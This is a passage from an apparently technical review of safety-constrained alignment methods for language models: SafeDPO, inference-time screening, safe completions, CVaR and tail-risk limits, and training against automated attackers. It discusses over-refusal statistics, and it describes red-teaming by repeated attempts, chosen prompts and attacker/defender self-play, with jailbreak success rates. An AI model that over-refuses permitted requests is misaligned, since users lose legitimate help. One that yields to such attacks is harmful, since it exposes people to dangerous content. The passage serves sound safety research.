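The training method may be part of the cause, though. In an experiment with eight open models, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026, *Suan*) found that SafeDPO was among the least harmful methods but refused too often and gave worse answers. Ordinary DPO had the same problems, although it doesn't impose a strict limit. Both methods train only on the gap between two responses. A model can widen that gap while making both responses less likely, which shifts probability to other text. Cherednichenko and Klypa saw the probability of the preferred responses fall in this way during training.

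Their method, Suan, adds a term that keeps the probability of each response close to the reference model's. Suan was nearly as safe as DPO, without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. They conclude that better training can avoid much of the trade-off. They did not compare Suan with Safe RLHF or test it against adaptive attacks.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *BSO* that SafeDPO belongs to a family of training methods with the same best policy, and that its margin corresponds to the penalty for an unsafe response. In theory, a larger penalty brings the policy closer to the strict limit. But on a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, a penalty of 30 gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety, and above 40 the model became less helpful without becoming safer. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a margin of 50 made SafeDPO less helpful. A very large penalty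 dominates the training signal, so the model learns little about which safe response is the most useful.

### Enforcing the limit while the model answers

A developer could also implement the strict solution without safety training, by training a model for helpfulness alone and drawing a new response whenever a test finds the last one harmful. The accepted responses would follow the strict policy exactly. In the example, the model trained without a limit gives the harmful answer 80% of the time, so it would need five attempts on average. Of the accepted answers, 82% would be partial answers and 18% refusals. If too many attempts failed on a prompt, the developer could use a stock refusal.

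InferenceGuard, the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), screens a response while the language model is still writing it, without changing the model. It tracks a remaining budget, an idea adapted from *Sauté RL*, and each partial response can use up some of it. The method generates several possible continuations and keeps the most promising. When the safety cost is available only for finished responses, a small network predicts it from the language model's internal state.

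Unlike Safe RLHF, InferenceGuard can therefore change course after a bad sentence.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their method stays within its budget almost surely, meaning with a probability approaching one. In their experiments, 91.04% of responses were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-v3. Alpaca-7B otherwise answers about half of such prompts harmfully, so its result is a big improvement, but it's still far from near-certainty. The search considers only a limited number of continuations, which may sometimes all be unsafe. Beaver-v3 had already been through three rounds of Safe RLHF and gave few harmful answers even without the method.

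The proof also requires safety costs that are never negative. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues call this a natural assumption for language models, but Safe RLHF's cost scores don't satisfy it. If safe sentences had negative costs, they would add to the remaining budget and offset a harmful sentence later in the same answer.

Chittepu and colleagues apply an average limit at the same stage. They set $\lambda$ on a small set of prompts, then sample several complete responses and return the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. A harmful response can still be returned if it is helpful enough. A strict version would remove every response with a positive cost before comparing the rest.

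### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI judged each response in another way when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

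Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response $i$ then receives a safety score $s_i$ and a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

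$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

The safety score is 1 for full compliance with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for minor or borderline ones. A response can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives. The training therefore discourages bare refusals as well as harmful answers.

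A very safe response can't offset a harmful one under this reward, because each response is scored on the product of its own helpfulness and safety, with no shared budget. But the reward isn't a strict limit. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 gets 0.7, more than a perfectly safe alternative with a helpfulness score of 0.6. A fully helpful answer that has a 10% chance of counting as a severe violation, and otherwise complies, also beats that alternative, with an expected reward of 0.9.

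The lowest possible reward is zero, and both a severe violation and a harmless but useless answer receive it. The product therefore can't reflect how much worse it is to help someone build a bomb than to give them a useless answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also o3 with GPT-5, using four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts. Safe-completion training made answers safer on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were considerably more helpful. The comparison of matched models is good evidence for judging the safety of answers rather than prompts, but it didn't test multiplying helpfulness by safety against a limit on average harm.

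The prompt still matters in one respect, because OpenAI's policy requires a refusal when a user states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be permitted. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps more of the older approach by leaving the boundary between answering and refusing in place, but it steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### When the cost model is wrong

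Under a strict limit, the policy must follow the cost model's judgment of every response, even when that judgment is wrong. In the three-response example, suppose the cost model wrongly gives the partial answer a cost of 1 instead of −1. The strict policy then refuses every time, and expected reward falls from 1.6 to zero. Under the average limit, the policy would still give the partial answer 22% of the time, but it would give the harmful one 41% of the time.

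If Safe RLHF's cost model had been used as a strict rule in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*'s test on harmless *XSTest* prompts, it would have banned at least 203 answers that human reviewers approved.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous, because training makes harmful answers more likely if the cost model misses them and their reward is high. Suppose the cost model misses one in every hundred of the harmful answers in the example. The reference model gives these missed answers only 0.2% of the time. The strict policy removes all the other harmful answers, but multiplies the weight of the missed ones by $e^4$, or about 55, because their reward is so high. Their probability rises to nearly 4%, about 20 times as high as before, while the cost model classifies every response as safe.

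The position of the limit also matters. If the scores are read as log-odds, a strict limit at zero permits the partial answer in the example, despite a 27% chance that annotators would call it unsafe. Moving the limit to −3 would reduce the highest permitted chance to about 5%, but it would also exclude the partial answer and leave only the refusal.

So a per-response limit guarantees only that the cost model scores every response as safe. A developer who uses one has to check the results with people or a separate judge. The gaps between RePO's 96% and 72%, and between SafeDPO's perfect score from GPT-4 and its 0.943 from human annotators, give some idea of how much the choice of judge matters.

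### Refusing as a safe action

Strict limits worked badly for robots in crowded navigation tasks, where hazards often lay on the way to the goal. A language model can refuse at any prompt, an option those robots lacked. Refusing takes one short response, needs no planning and doesn't depend on what came before. A model never has to give a harmful answer, whereas Ma and colleagues' car can start too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

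The nearest equivalent in robotics is the emergency stop in Wachi and colleagues' experiments, where the robot never violated a constraint. A strict limit is also realistic for a robot that can stop safely at any moment.

A model that always refuses is safe but useless, like a robot that never moves. Tetteh and Fleming found that safety training worked on tasks where safe behaviour was both frequent and rewarding. Language tasks often meet this condition, because there are many ways to help with part of a request. A person who asks how car thieves work can get an overview of common methods without instructions for stealing a car. In the three-response example, the strict policy earns 1.6 instead of nothing because the partial answer is available.

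But some requests have no useful safe answer, and refusing can itself do harm. If someone asks what to do about a friend's overdose, the safest response is correct medical advice, and a refusal could lead to the friend's death. If the cost model gave every polite refusal a very low score, even a strict limit would permit this one. To prevent this, annotators would have to label refusals in emergencies as unsafe, and the model would have to learn to distinguish real emergencies from pretexts.

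## Limits on the worst fraction of responses

A developer can limit the average cost of the worst responses, such as the worst 1%, if they find a limit on the overall average too lenient and a limit on every response too strict. Banks and roboticists use such measures, and several groups have recently applied them to language models. How much this limit adds depends on how rare the harm is and on whether "worst" means the worst answers to one prompt or the worst across all prompts.

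### Measuring the tail

Suppose we line up a policy's responses from the lowest cost to the highest. The quantile function $Q(q)$ gives the cost a fraction $q$ of the way along the line, so $Q(0.5)$ is the median. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the cost at the point where the worst fraction α begins, and CVaR is the average cost beyond that point:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : \Pr(C > z) \le \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(q)\,dq.$$

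In the earlier example of 100 equally likely responses, 90 cost 0, nine cost 1 and one costs 11. At the 5% level, VaR is 1 and CVaR is (11 + 4 × 1)/5 = 3. If the worst response cost 1,100 instead of 11, VaR would still be 1, but CVaR would rise to about 221. A limit on VaR only limits the frequency of harm, because VaR at level α is at most $d$ exactly when no more than a fraction α of responses cost more than $d$.

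CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst fraction and no weight to the rest. A spectral risk measure can increase the weight gradually:

$$\rho_\phi(C) = \int_0^1 \phi(q)\,Q(q)\,dq,$$

where the weight $\phi(q)$ is never negative, never decreases as $q$ rises, and averages 1. A constant weight gives the ordinary average. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction α and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. With the weight $2q$, which rises steadily from the safest response to the worst, the example scores about 0.39, nearly twice its average of 0.2.

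First-order stochastic dominance compares two policies without requiring a choice of weights. Policy A dominates policy B if its cost is at least as low at every quantile, $Q_A(q) \le Q_B(q)$ for all $q$. It then does at least as well on the average, on CVaR at every level and on every other spectral measure. But this test leaves many pairs of policies unranked. A policy for which 15 of 100 responses cost 1 and the rest cost nothing has a lower average and a much milder worst case than the policy in the example, but it causes some harm more often, so neither dominates the other.

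### The case from robotics

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, want a measure of risk between the average and the worst case. They doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average, but a car that must never crash would never leave the garage. A designer could keep the average and raise the cost of crashes until the car behaves well, but they warn that this quickly turns into "cost function hacking". A limit on the probability of a crash suits events that either happen or don't, but it doesn't account for how bad the crash is.

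To decide which measures are sensible, they imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover what the robot might cost. The size of the deposit is the robot's risk. They propose six rules for setting it:

- A robot that costs at least as much as another, whatever happens, needs at least as large a deposit.
- A certain extra cost of $100 adds exactly $100.
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
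- Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, their deposits simply add up, because neither offsets the other.
- Only the probabilities of the different costs matter, not which events cause them.

CVaR follows all six rules, but VaR can break the rule about two robots. If each of two robots independently has a 4% chance of costing 100, each has a VaR of 0 at the 5% level. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the pair has a VaR of 100, more than the sum of their separate VaRs. Majumdar and Pavone note that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

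The average and the worst case also follow all six rules, so the rules give no reason to prefer CVaR to an average. That preference is based on the passenger's reaction. The rules are also meant for costs measured in money. Safe RLHF's scores are log-odds, so their CVaR partly measures how certain annotators would be about the worst responses.

In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) worked out how to train a policy under these limits. They minimise expected cost while limiting either the probability of a high cost or the CVaR of the cost, and derive the gradients needed for the multiplier method. Dai and colleagues credit the 2017 version of this paper for their strict starting objective.

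Algorithms can handle CVaR because it is the solution to a simple minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best value of $\eta$ is the VaR. In the example, $\eta = 1$ gives 1 + 20 × 0.1 = 3, as before. For any fixed $\eta$, the formula contains only an ordinary average, so we can use $\max(C-\eta, 0)$ as the cost and adjust $\eta$ during training. RePO, which counts only the positive part of each cost, uses the same penalty with $\eta$ fixed at zero.

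### Tail limits and negative scores

A CVaR limit removes much of the safety compensation that negative scores make possible. CVaR is never lower than VaR, so if CVaR at level α is at most 0, no more than a fraction α of responses can score above 0, however low the others score. Peng and colleagues' example, with one response at −10 and another at 5, meets an average limit of 0 but fails a CVaR limit of 0 at the 50% level, because the worst half averages 5.

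Harmless responses can still offset harmful ones within the tail. If half of the worst 10% of responses score 5 and the other half score −5, the CVaR is 0 and the policy passes, even though 5% of its responses are harmful.

In the earlier example with a refusal, a partial answer and a harmful answer, the best policy under a CVaR limit of 0 at the 10% level gives the harmful answer 2% of the time, the partial answer 80% and the refusal 18%. The worst 10% of responses then consists of the 2% that are harmful, at a cost of 4, and 8% that are partial answers, at a cost of −1, so their average cost is 0. Expected reward is about 1.7. The limit of −3 on average cost allowed more harmful answers (9%) and gave a lower expected reward (1.0).

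The CVaR limit does better because it doesn't reward the model for replacing partial answers with refusals. Both kinds of response have a cost of at most $\eta$, which is −1 here, so neither incurs a penalty, and they keep the same proportions as under the per-response limit. At the 1% level, the harmful share falls to 0.2%.

### When harm is rarer than the tail

CVaR is much less useful when costs are never negative and harmful responses make up less than the fraction α. Every response outside the worst fraction then costs zero, so the worst fraction contains all of the cost:

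$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(q)\,dq = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{1} Q(q)\,dq = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

A CVaR limit of $d$ is then the same as an average limit of $\alpha d$. It is stricter than an average limit of $d$, but the developer could have got the same result by lowering the threshold. It also can't distinguish a rare catastrophe from a more common nuisance with the same average:

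| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cost of each | 1 | 100 |
| Average cost | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CVaR at 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at 1% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.01% | 1 | 100 |

Only levels below 1%, the frequency of model A's harm, reveal that model B's failures are worse.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove a related result for robots. If cost is never negative, an average limit guarantees only that CVaR is at most the limit divided by α, apart from estimation error. They treat this as a reason to limit CVaR directly. That makes sense for robots that incur some cost in most episodes, because CVaR then measures something the average does not. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, for example, one robot's cost averaged 47 overall and 110 in the worst tenth of episodes, far below the maximum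 of 470 consistent with that overall average.

Harmful responses from a trained chatbot are much rarer, at 2.45% for Beaver-v3 even on difficult prompts. CVaR methods for language models have mostly used levels between 10% and 90%, so the tail is much larger than the share of harmful responses. With scores like Safe RLHF's, the tail then also includes safe answers that scored close to the threshold for harm, and training pushes their scores down too.

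Much smaller levels would single out the worst harms, but they require very many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that a naive CVaR method discards every sample outside the worst fraction, which at a level of 0.01% means 9,999 of every 10,000.

### One prompt or all prompts

A developer also has to decide whether to take the worst fraction from many responses to the same prompt or from responses to all prompts together. The two choices can give very different results.

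Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other response a cost of 0. One model responds harmfully half the time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Another has a 0.5% chance of responding harmfully to any given prompt. Both have an average cost of 0.005 and, over all prompts together, a CVaR of 0.05 at the 10% level, which is the average cost of the worst 10% of responses.

Another measure computes the CVaR separately for each prompt and averages the results. The first model has a CVaR of 1 on its bad prompt and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.01. The second has 0.05 on every prompt. This measure rates the first model as five times safer, even though its failure is predictable, because it penalises occasional harm from random sampling more than prompts that regularly produce harm. A separate limit for each prompt would catch the predictable failure.

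Pooling all prompts also offers some protection when the population of users changes, because CVaR at level α is the highest average that could result if no outcome became more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues object, like Peng and colleagues, that Safe RLHF lets good scores offset bad ones. Their algorithm pools completions from different prompts and ranks them by reward minus the penalty for drift. It first updates the model on the whole batch, because the model needs to train on successes as well as failures, then gradually narrows to the lowest-ranked fraction α, between 20% and 40% in their tests of different settings. The algorithm maximises reward in the worst cases and sets no cost limit.

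They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to complete film reviews favourably and to complete online comments without toxicity. For the most negative review openings, the new model's completions had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −2.61 for the original model. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the scores were −1.11 for the new method and −1.51 for ordinary RLHF in a single run. However, a better score did not always mean a better review. One of the new model's completions follows a complaint about an awful film and its stupid plot by saying that the acting was fantastic.

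These scores are averages for the hardest prompts rather than for the worst completions, so they don't directly measure the tail that the method trains on. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 also raised the average reward over 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76. In theory, concentrating on a smaller tail should lower the average, if anything, so part of the improvement probably came from training more on difficult examples.

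Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, take the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, then average over prompts. They describe Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse RLHF the same way, but that algorithm selects the worst completions from a batch of different prompts.

The method is meant to let users adjust how cautious a model is. During training, the model receives the level α with the prompt, and a second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and level. Training uses levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a user can then choose a level in between without retraining. Adding the level to the prompt as text worked less well than letting it change some of the model's parameters.

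The main experiments use Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. One task scores responses with the Peking University group's cost model, reversed so that higher is safer. At a level of 0.2, which was not used in training, the adjustable model's worst fifth of responses averaged 8.54. A model trained only for that level scored 8.58, and a model trained at 0.9 scored 5.57. So the adjustment works, and training for a larger tail leaves the worst responses more harmful.

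It isn't clear that users would need to adjust anything, though. A fixed model trained at 0.1 came within 0.06 of the adjustable one at all four skipped levels, which is less than the variation between training runs. The task scored only harmfulness, so it did not penalize extra caution. On film reviews, the adjustable model had a larger advantage at the 0.8 level (0.90 against 0.79), but those results varied by more than 0.2 between runs.

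### Risk at each token

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) accounts for risk at every token. Its theory applies a risk measure to the possible continuations at each token and uses the result to evaluate the token before.

Nesting risk measures in this way is more cautious than applying CVaR once to finished responses. Suppose a response is harmful only if two tokens in a row go wrong, each with a probability of 10%. Harm then occurs 1% of the time, and if it has a cost of 1, CVaR at the 10% level is 0.1. The nested version gives 1, because the worst tenth of first tokens all go wrong, and after any of them, the worst tenth of second tokens all go wrong too.

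In practice, the training loss is similar to DPO's and has no estimate of harm for each token. The risk measure is instead applied to the log-ratio between the next-token probabilities of the model being trained and those of an earlier version trained only to be helpful. If the risk measure were a plain average, this would be a KL divergence. The "tail" therefore consists of the tokens on which the two models differ most. Harm enters only through annotators' preferences between whole responses, so the method controls unusual drift from the earlier model more directly than it controls rare harms.

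They also replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed, deliberately large weight on safety, then average the new model's parameters with those of the helpful model to soften the effect.

DeepSeek-R1 judged their models to have a better overall balance of safety and helpfulness than Safe RLHF's on 83 provocative prompts from Safe RLHF and 129 ordinary ones. Their models' harmlessness scores also varied less. But we can learn very little from 83 prompts about failures that happen once in a thousand responses.

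Zhang and colleagues also used R-Judge, a benchmark of risky interactions that tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour. In its tests with injection attacks, the CVaR version identified 81% of unsafe cases and correctly cleared 49% of safe ones. SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages, identified 83% and cleared 23%. The CVaR version was better at judging others' behaviour, but its own worst answers could still be just as bad.

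### Comparing whole distributions

RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, is the most direct replacement for Safe RLHF's average. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, keep the reward model, the cost model and the multiplier. But they compare the policy's costs with the reference model's at every quantile, pooled over all prompts. The limit is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

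where $w(q)$ is a weight of the developer's choice and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. To turn this into a training signal, they estimate the quantiles from sampled responses and use a smoothed calculation of how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

Despite its name, RAD doesn't enforce dominance. The integral adds up the improvements at quantiles where the policy is better than the reference model and leaves out the quantiles where it is worse. Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 5, and that after training these costs become −14 and 15. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which meets a requirement of 10 even though the harmful responses have become much worse.

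The average cost in this example falls by 9.8, so a limit requiring it to fall by 10 would reject the policy. With equal weights, RAD's constraint is therefore weaker than the corresponding average limit. Enforcing dominance would require summing the deteriorations instead and constraining that sum to be zero. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the deteriorations disappear, and say they typically shrink towards zero during training.

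They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using BeaverTails, an earlier dataset from the Peking University group. RAD had to improve on the reference model by 10. Since the reference model's average cost was about 0, they gave Safe RLHF a threshold of −10. They trained each version three times. The table gives averages and standard deviations for Safe RLHF and four of the seven weightings:

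| Method | Responses scored as safe | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% ± 0 | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% ± 15.0 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| RAD, CVaR weights (worst 10%) | 97% ± 0 | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% ± 2.1 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 52.2% ± 7.0 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

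The starting model gave safe responses 55% of the time. CVaR weights raised this to 97%, four percentage points above Safe RLHF, but reduced average cost only about 92% as much as Safe RLHF did. One would expect this from a limit that doesn't reward making safe responses even safer. About 7% of Safe RLHF's responses scored as harmful, so a 10% tail was large enough to include all of them. At that level, CVaR weights probably worked much like RePO's positive part, by concentrating the penalty on harmful answers.

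The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF, measured by how often the reward model scored its answers higher, while the power and exponential versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. RAD also used a simpler training algorithm than Safe RLHF's PPO, which could have affected the results. The version with equal weights used the same simpler algorithm and was no safer than Safe RLHF, so the emphasis on the tail more likely explains the safety gain. But that version's results varied so much between runs that the comparison isn't conclusive.

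The cost model used in training also determined which responses counted as safe. HarmBench is a better check because its harmful requests were not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful. The CVaR version won 28.6% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, tied 46.5% and lost 24.9%. Its lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure, so it could easily be due to chance. Power weights rise with the square of the quantile, so they emphasise the tail without ignoring the other responses. Their lead was more convincing, at 9.7 points with standard deviations below 3.

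Even a clear win on HarmBench wouldn't show that a model avoids catastrophes. The judge only picks the less harmful response, so replacing a crude insult with a mild one counts as much as withholding instructions for a weapon.

### Exponential weights

A developer can also avoid choosing a worst fraction by using entropic risk, which gives exponentially more weight to higher costs:

$$\frac{1}{b}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{bC}\big], \qquad b > 0.$$

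With $b = 1$, model A in the earlier table scores 0.017 and model B scores about 91, although they have the same average and CVaR at 1%. The measure distinguishes them easily, but the scores depend heavily on the units of cost and on a few extreme values.

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that use software tools. Its tasks are harmless in themselves, but a hidden hazard occasionally makes acting without checking disastrous. Ordinary training compares several attempts at the same request and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Because checking takes effort and is usually unnecessary, the models learn to skip it. TAP gives each attempt a weight that grows exponentially as its reward falls, so the tail consists of the worst attempts at a single request.

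Before training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31% of CAPE-Bench episodes with a hazard. This rose to 86% after ordinary training and 91% after a version with a multiplier, but fell to 0% with TAP. The improvement was smaller elsewhere. On the paper's own benchmark, SafeTask, TAP reduced harm from 92% to 67%, and another model, OLMo-3-7B, improved only from 85% to 82%.

TAP responds more to how unusual a failure is than to how much damage it does. Before applying the weights, it rescales the rewards in each group of attempts to have the same spread. If one attempt in 16 fails and the others do equally well, the failure gets a rescaled score of about −3.9 whether it loses 100 points or 10,000. The model also has to encounter failures to learn from them. Dong and colleagues made hazards appear in 40% of training episodes, then adjusted the weights to reflect the hazards' true frequency. They could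 do this because they knew what the hazards were and had added them.

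## Users who choose their prompts to cause harm

A limit on cost covers only some collection of prompts, whether it applies to the average, the worst fraction or every response. The developer assembles that collection, but a user who wants harmful answers has no reason to draw prompts from it. Write $D(x)$ for the share of prompt $x$ in the training collection and $\bar c(x)$ for the model's average cost on that prompt. An expected-cost limit applies to

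$$J_c = \sum_x D(x)\,\bar c(x).$$

A hostile user looks for a prompt $x$ with a high average cost $\bar c(x)$ and sends it every time, however rare it was in training. Even if costs are never negative, the overall average cost $J_c$ implies only that $\bar c(x) \le J_c/D(x)$, where $D(x)$ is the prompt's share in training. If that share is one in a million and the overall average cost is 0.001, the bound is 1,000, which is useless when no response can cost more than 1.

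Robot benchmarks have no such user, because the simulator draws each layout at random. A robot that crashes in one layout in a million and runs 1,000 episodes a day will crash about once every three years. If a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon in response to one prompt in a million, somebody who finds that prompt can get the instructions right away and post the prompt for others to use.

### What a tail limit covers

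A CVaR limit over all prompts covers some changes in the user population, and we can work out exactly which. Suppose new users can send any mixture of prompts $Q$, as long as no prompt becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in training. The highest average cost they could cause is the CVaR at level α of the prompts' costs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\bar c) \;=\; \max_Q \Big\{ \sum_x Q(x)\,\bar c(x) \;:\; Q(x) \le \frac{D(x)}{\alpha} \text{ for every } x \Big\}.$$

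The worst mixture gives the worst prompt the largest share it can have, $D(x)/\alpha$, then does the same for the next worst, and so on until the shares add up to 1. These prompts originally made up a fraction α of the collection, and their shares have all grown by the same factor, so the new average is the average cost of the worst fraction α.

For example, suppose 1% of training prompts are questions about dangerous chemistry, and the model answers a tenth of them harmfully, at a cost of 1 each, but causes no other harm. The average cost is 0.001 and the CVaR at the 10% level is 0.01. If such questions became ten times as common, the average cost would rise to 0.01, so a developer who had limited the CVaR to 0.01 would have been prepared. Limiting the CVaR of all responses pooled together covers the same shifts, because that CVaR is at least as high.

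Chittepu and colleagues hope that controlling the tail will also reduce failures on unfamiliar prompts, and RAD's small advantage on HarmBench is consistent with that. But the formula above applies only to prompts already in the collection.

A single attacker can shift the distribution of prompts much more than a change in the user population does. If a prompt makes up one in a million of the training collection, a limit at the 10% level (α = 0.1) covers users who send it up to ten times in a million. An attacker who sends only that prompt makes it a million times as common, so α would have to be one in a million to cover that attacker.

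Safe RLHF used only about 5,000 prompts in each round. Each prompt in such a collection has a share of at least one in several thousand, and every other prompt has a share of zero. Once α falls below the smallest nonzero share, CVaR equals the cost of the worst training prompt. Lowering α further still gives no weight to prompts outside the collection, because zero multiplied by $1/\alpha$ is zero. Training for a per-response limit has the same weakness.

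### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt to elicit harmful output has an independent probability $p$ = 0.1% of succeeding, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to reduce $p$ to about one in 100,000.

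Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one in 1,000 wordings of a request always works and the others never do. Repeating a wording that failed is pointless, but an attacker who tries 1,000 randomly chosen wordings has about a 63% chance that at least one works. Some requests may also be much harder to get answered than others, however the attacker words them.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DACE* with an automated attacker that made ten attempts at each of 158 harmful requests, each in a multi-turn conversation. Against their best-defended version of Qwen2.5-7B, 37.5% of attempts succeeded, and 79.1% of requests succeeded at least once. That share would have been over 99% if the attempts were independent, so successes were concentrated on some requests, but ten attempts still succeeded on about twice as many requests as a single attempt would.

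Safety training also helps less against users who try repeatedly. It reduced the success rate of single attempts by 26%, from 50.7% for the original model, but reduced the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked by only 17%, from 94.9%.

### Red-team prompts in Safe RLHF

Before the second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues had their researchers red-team the current model, deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses that the original prompts had missed. The prompts they added made up about 9% of the collection in the second round and 11% in the third. Dai and colleagues credit these prompts with making the models more harmless, which is plausible, though other things also changed between rounds.

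Adding red-team prompts changes the collection, but the limit still applies to the average cost over the whole collection. Suppose the model had a cost of 5 on every red-team prompt in the third round and −5 on everything else. Its average cost would be about −3.9, which meets the threshold of −3 even though every attack succeeds. A separate limit for the red-team prompts, with its own multiplier, would prevent this.

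A separate limit still wouldn't account for attacks on the finished model, because the researchers wrote their prompts against Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, and an attacker would look for weaknesses in Beaver-v3. Some of the red-team prompts were also in the evaluation, so Beaver-v3's low rate of harmful answers partly reflects how well it resisted attacks written for its predecessors. A new red team targeting Beaver-v3 might have found a higher rate.

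### Training against an automated attacker

A developer can automate the red team and run it throughout training. Several groups have done this by setting up a game between two language models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites a request to mislead the defender while keeping the request's meaning. The defender answers, and a third model judges the result. The prompt distribution therefore changes as the defender does. The judge assesses individual answers, and none of these games sets a cost budget.

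*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues saw this problem when they tested a rival defence on a Llama model. The defence stopped nearly all harmful answers but reduced the share of harmless *XSTest* prompts answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

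The theory behind Self-RedTeam treats the game as zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\; \max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\; y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

where $\pi_A$ is the attacker, $\pi_D$ is the defender and a negative $r$ means an unsafe answer. Liu and colleagues prove that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender is safe on every prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its average score at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt gave it a negative average score, the attacker would switch to that prompt.

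Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that this guarantees safety only in expectation. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, half of the defender's answers could score 1 and half −1, which is again safety compensation, but among the answers to a single prompt. Their own game therefore requires the defender to give the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since refusing is safe, the best answer must be safe too, so the guarantee covers every response.

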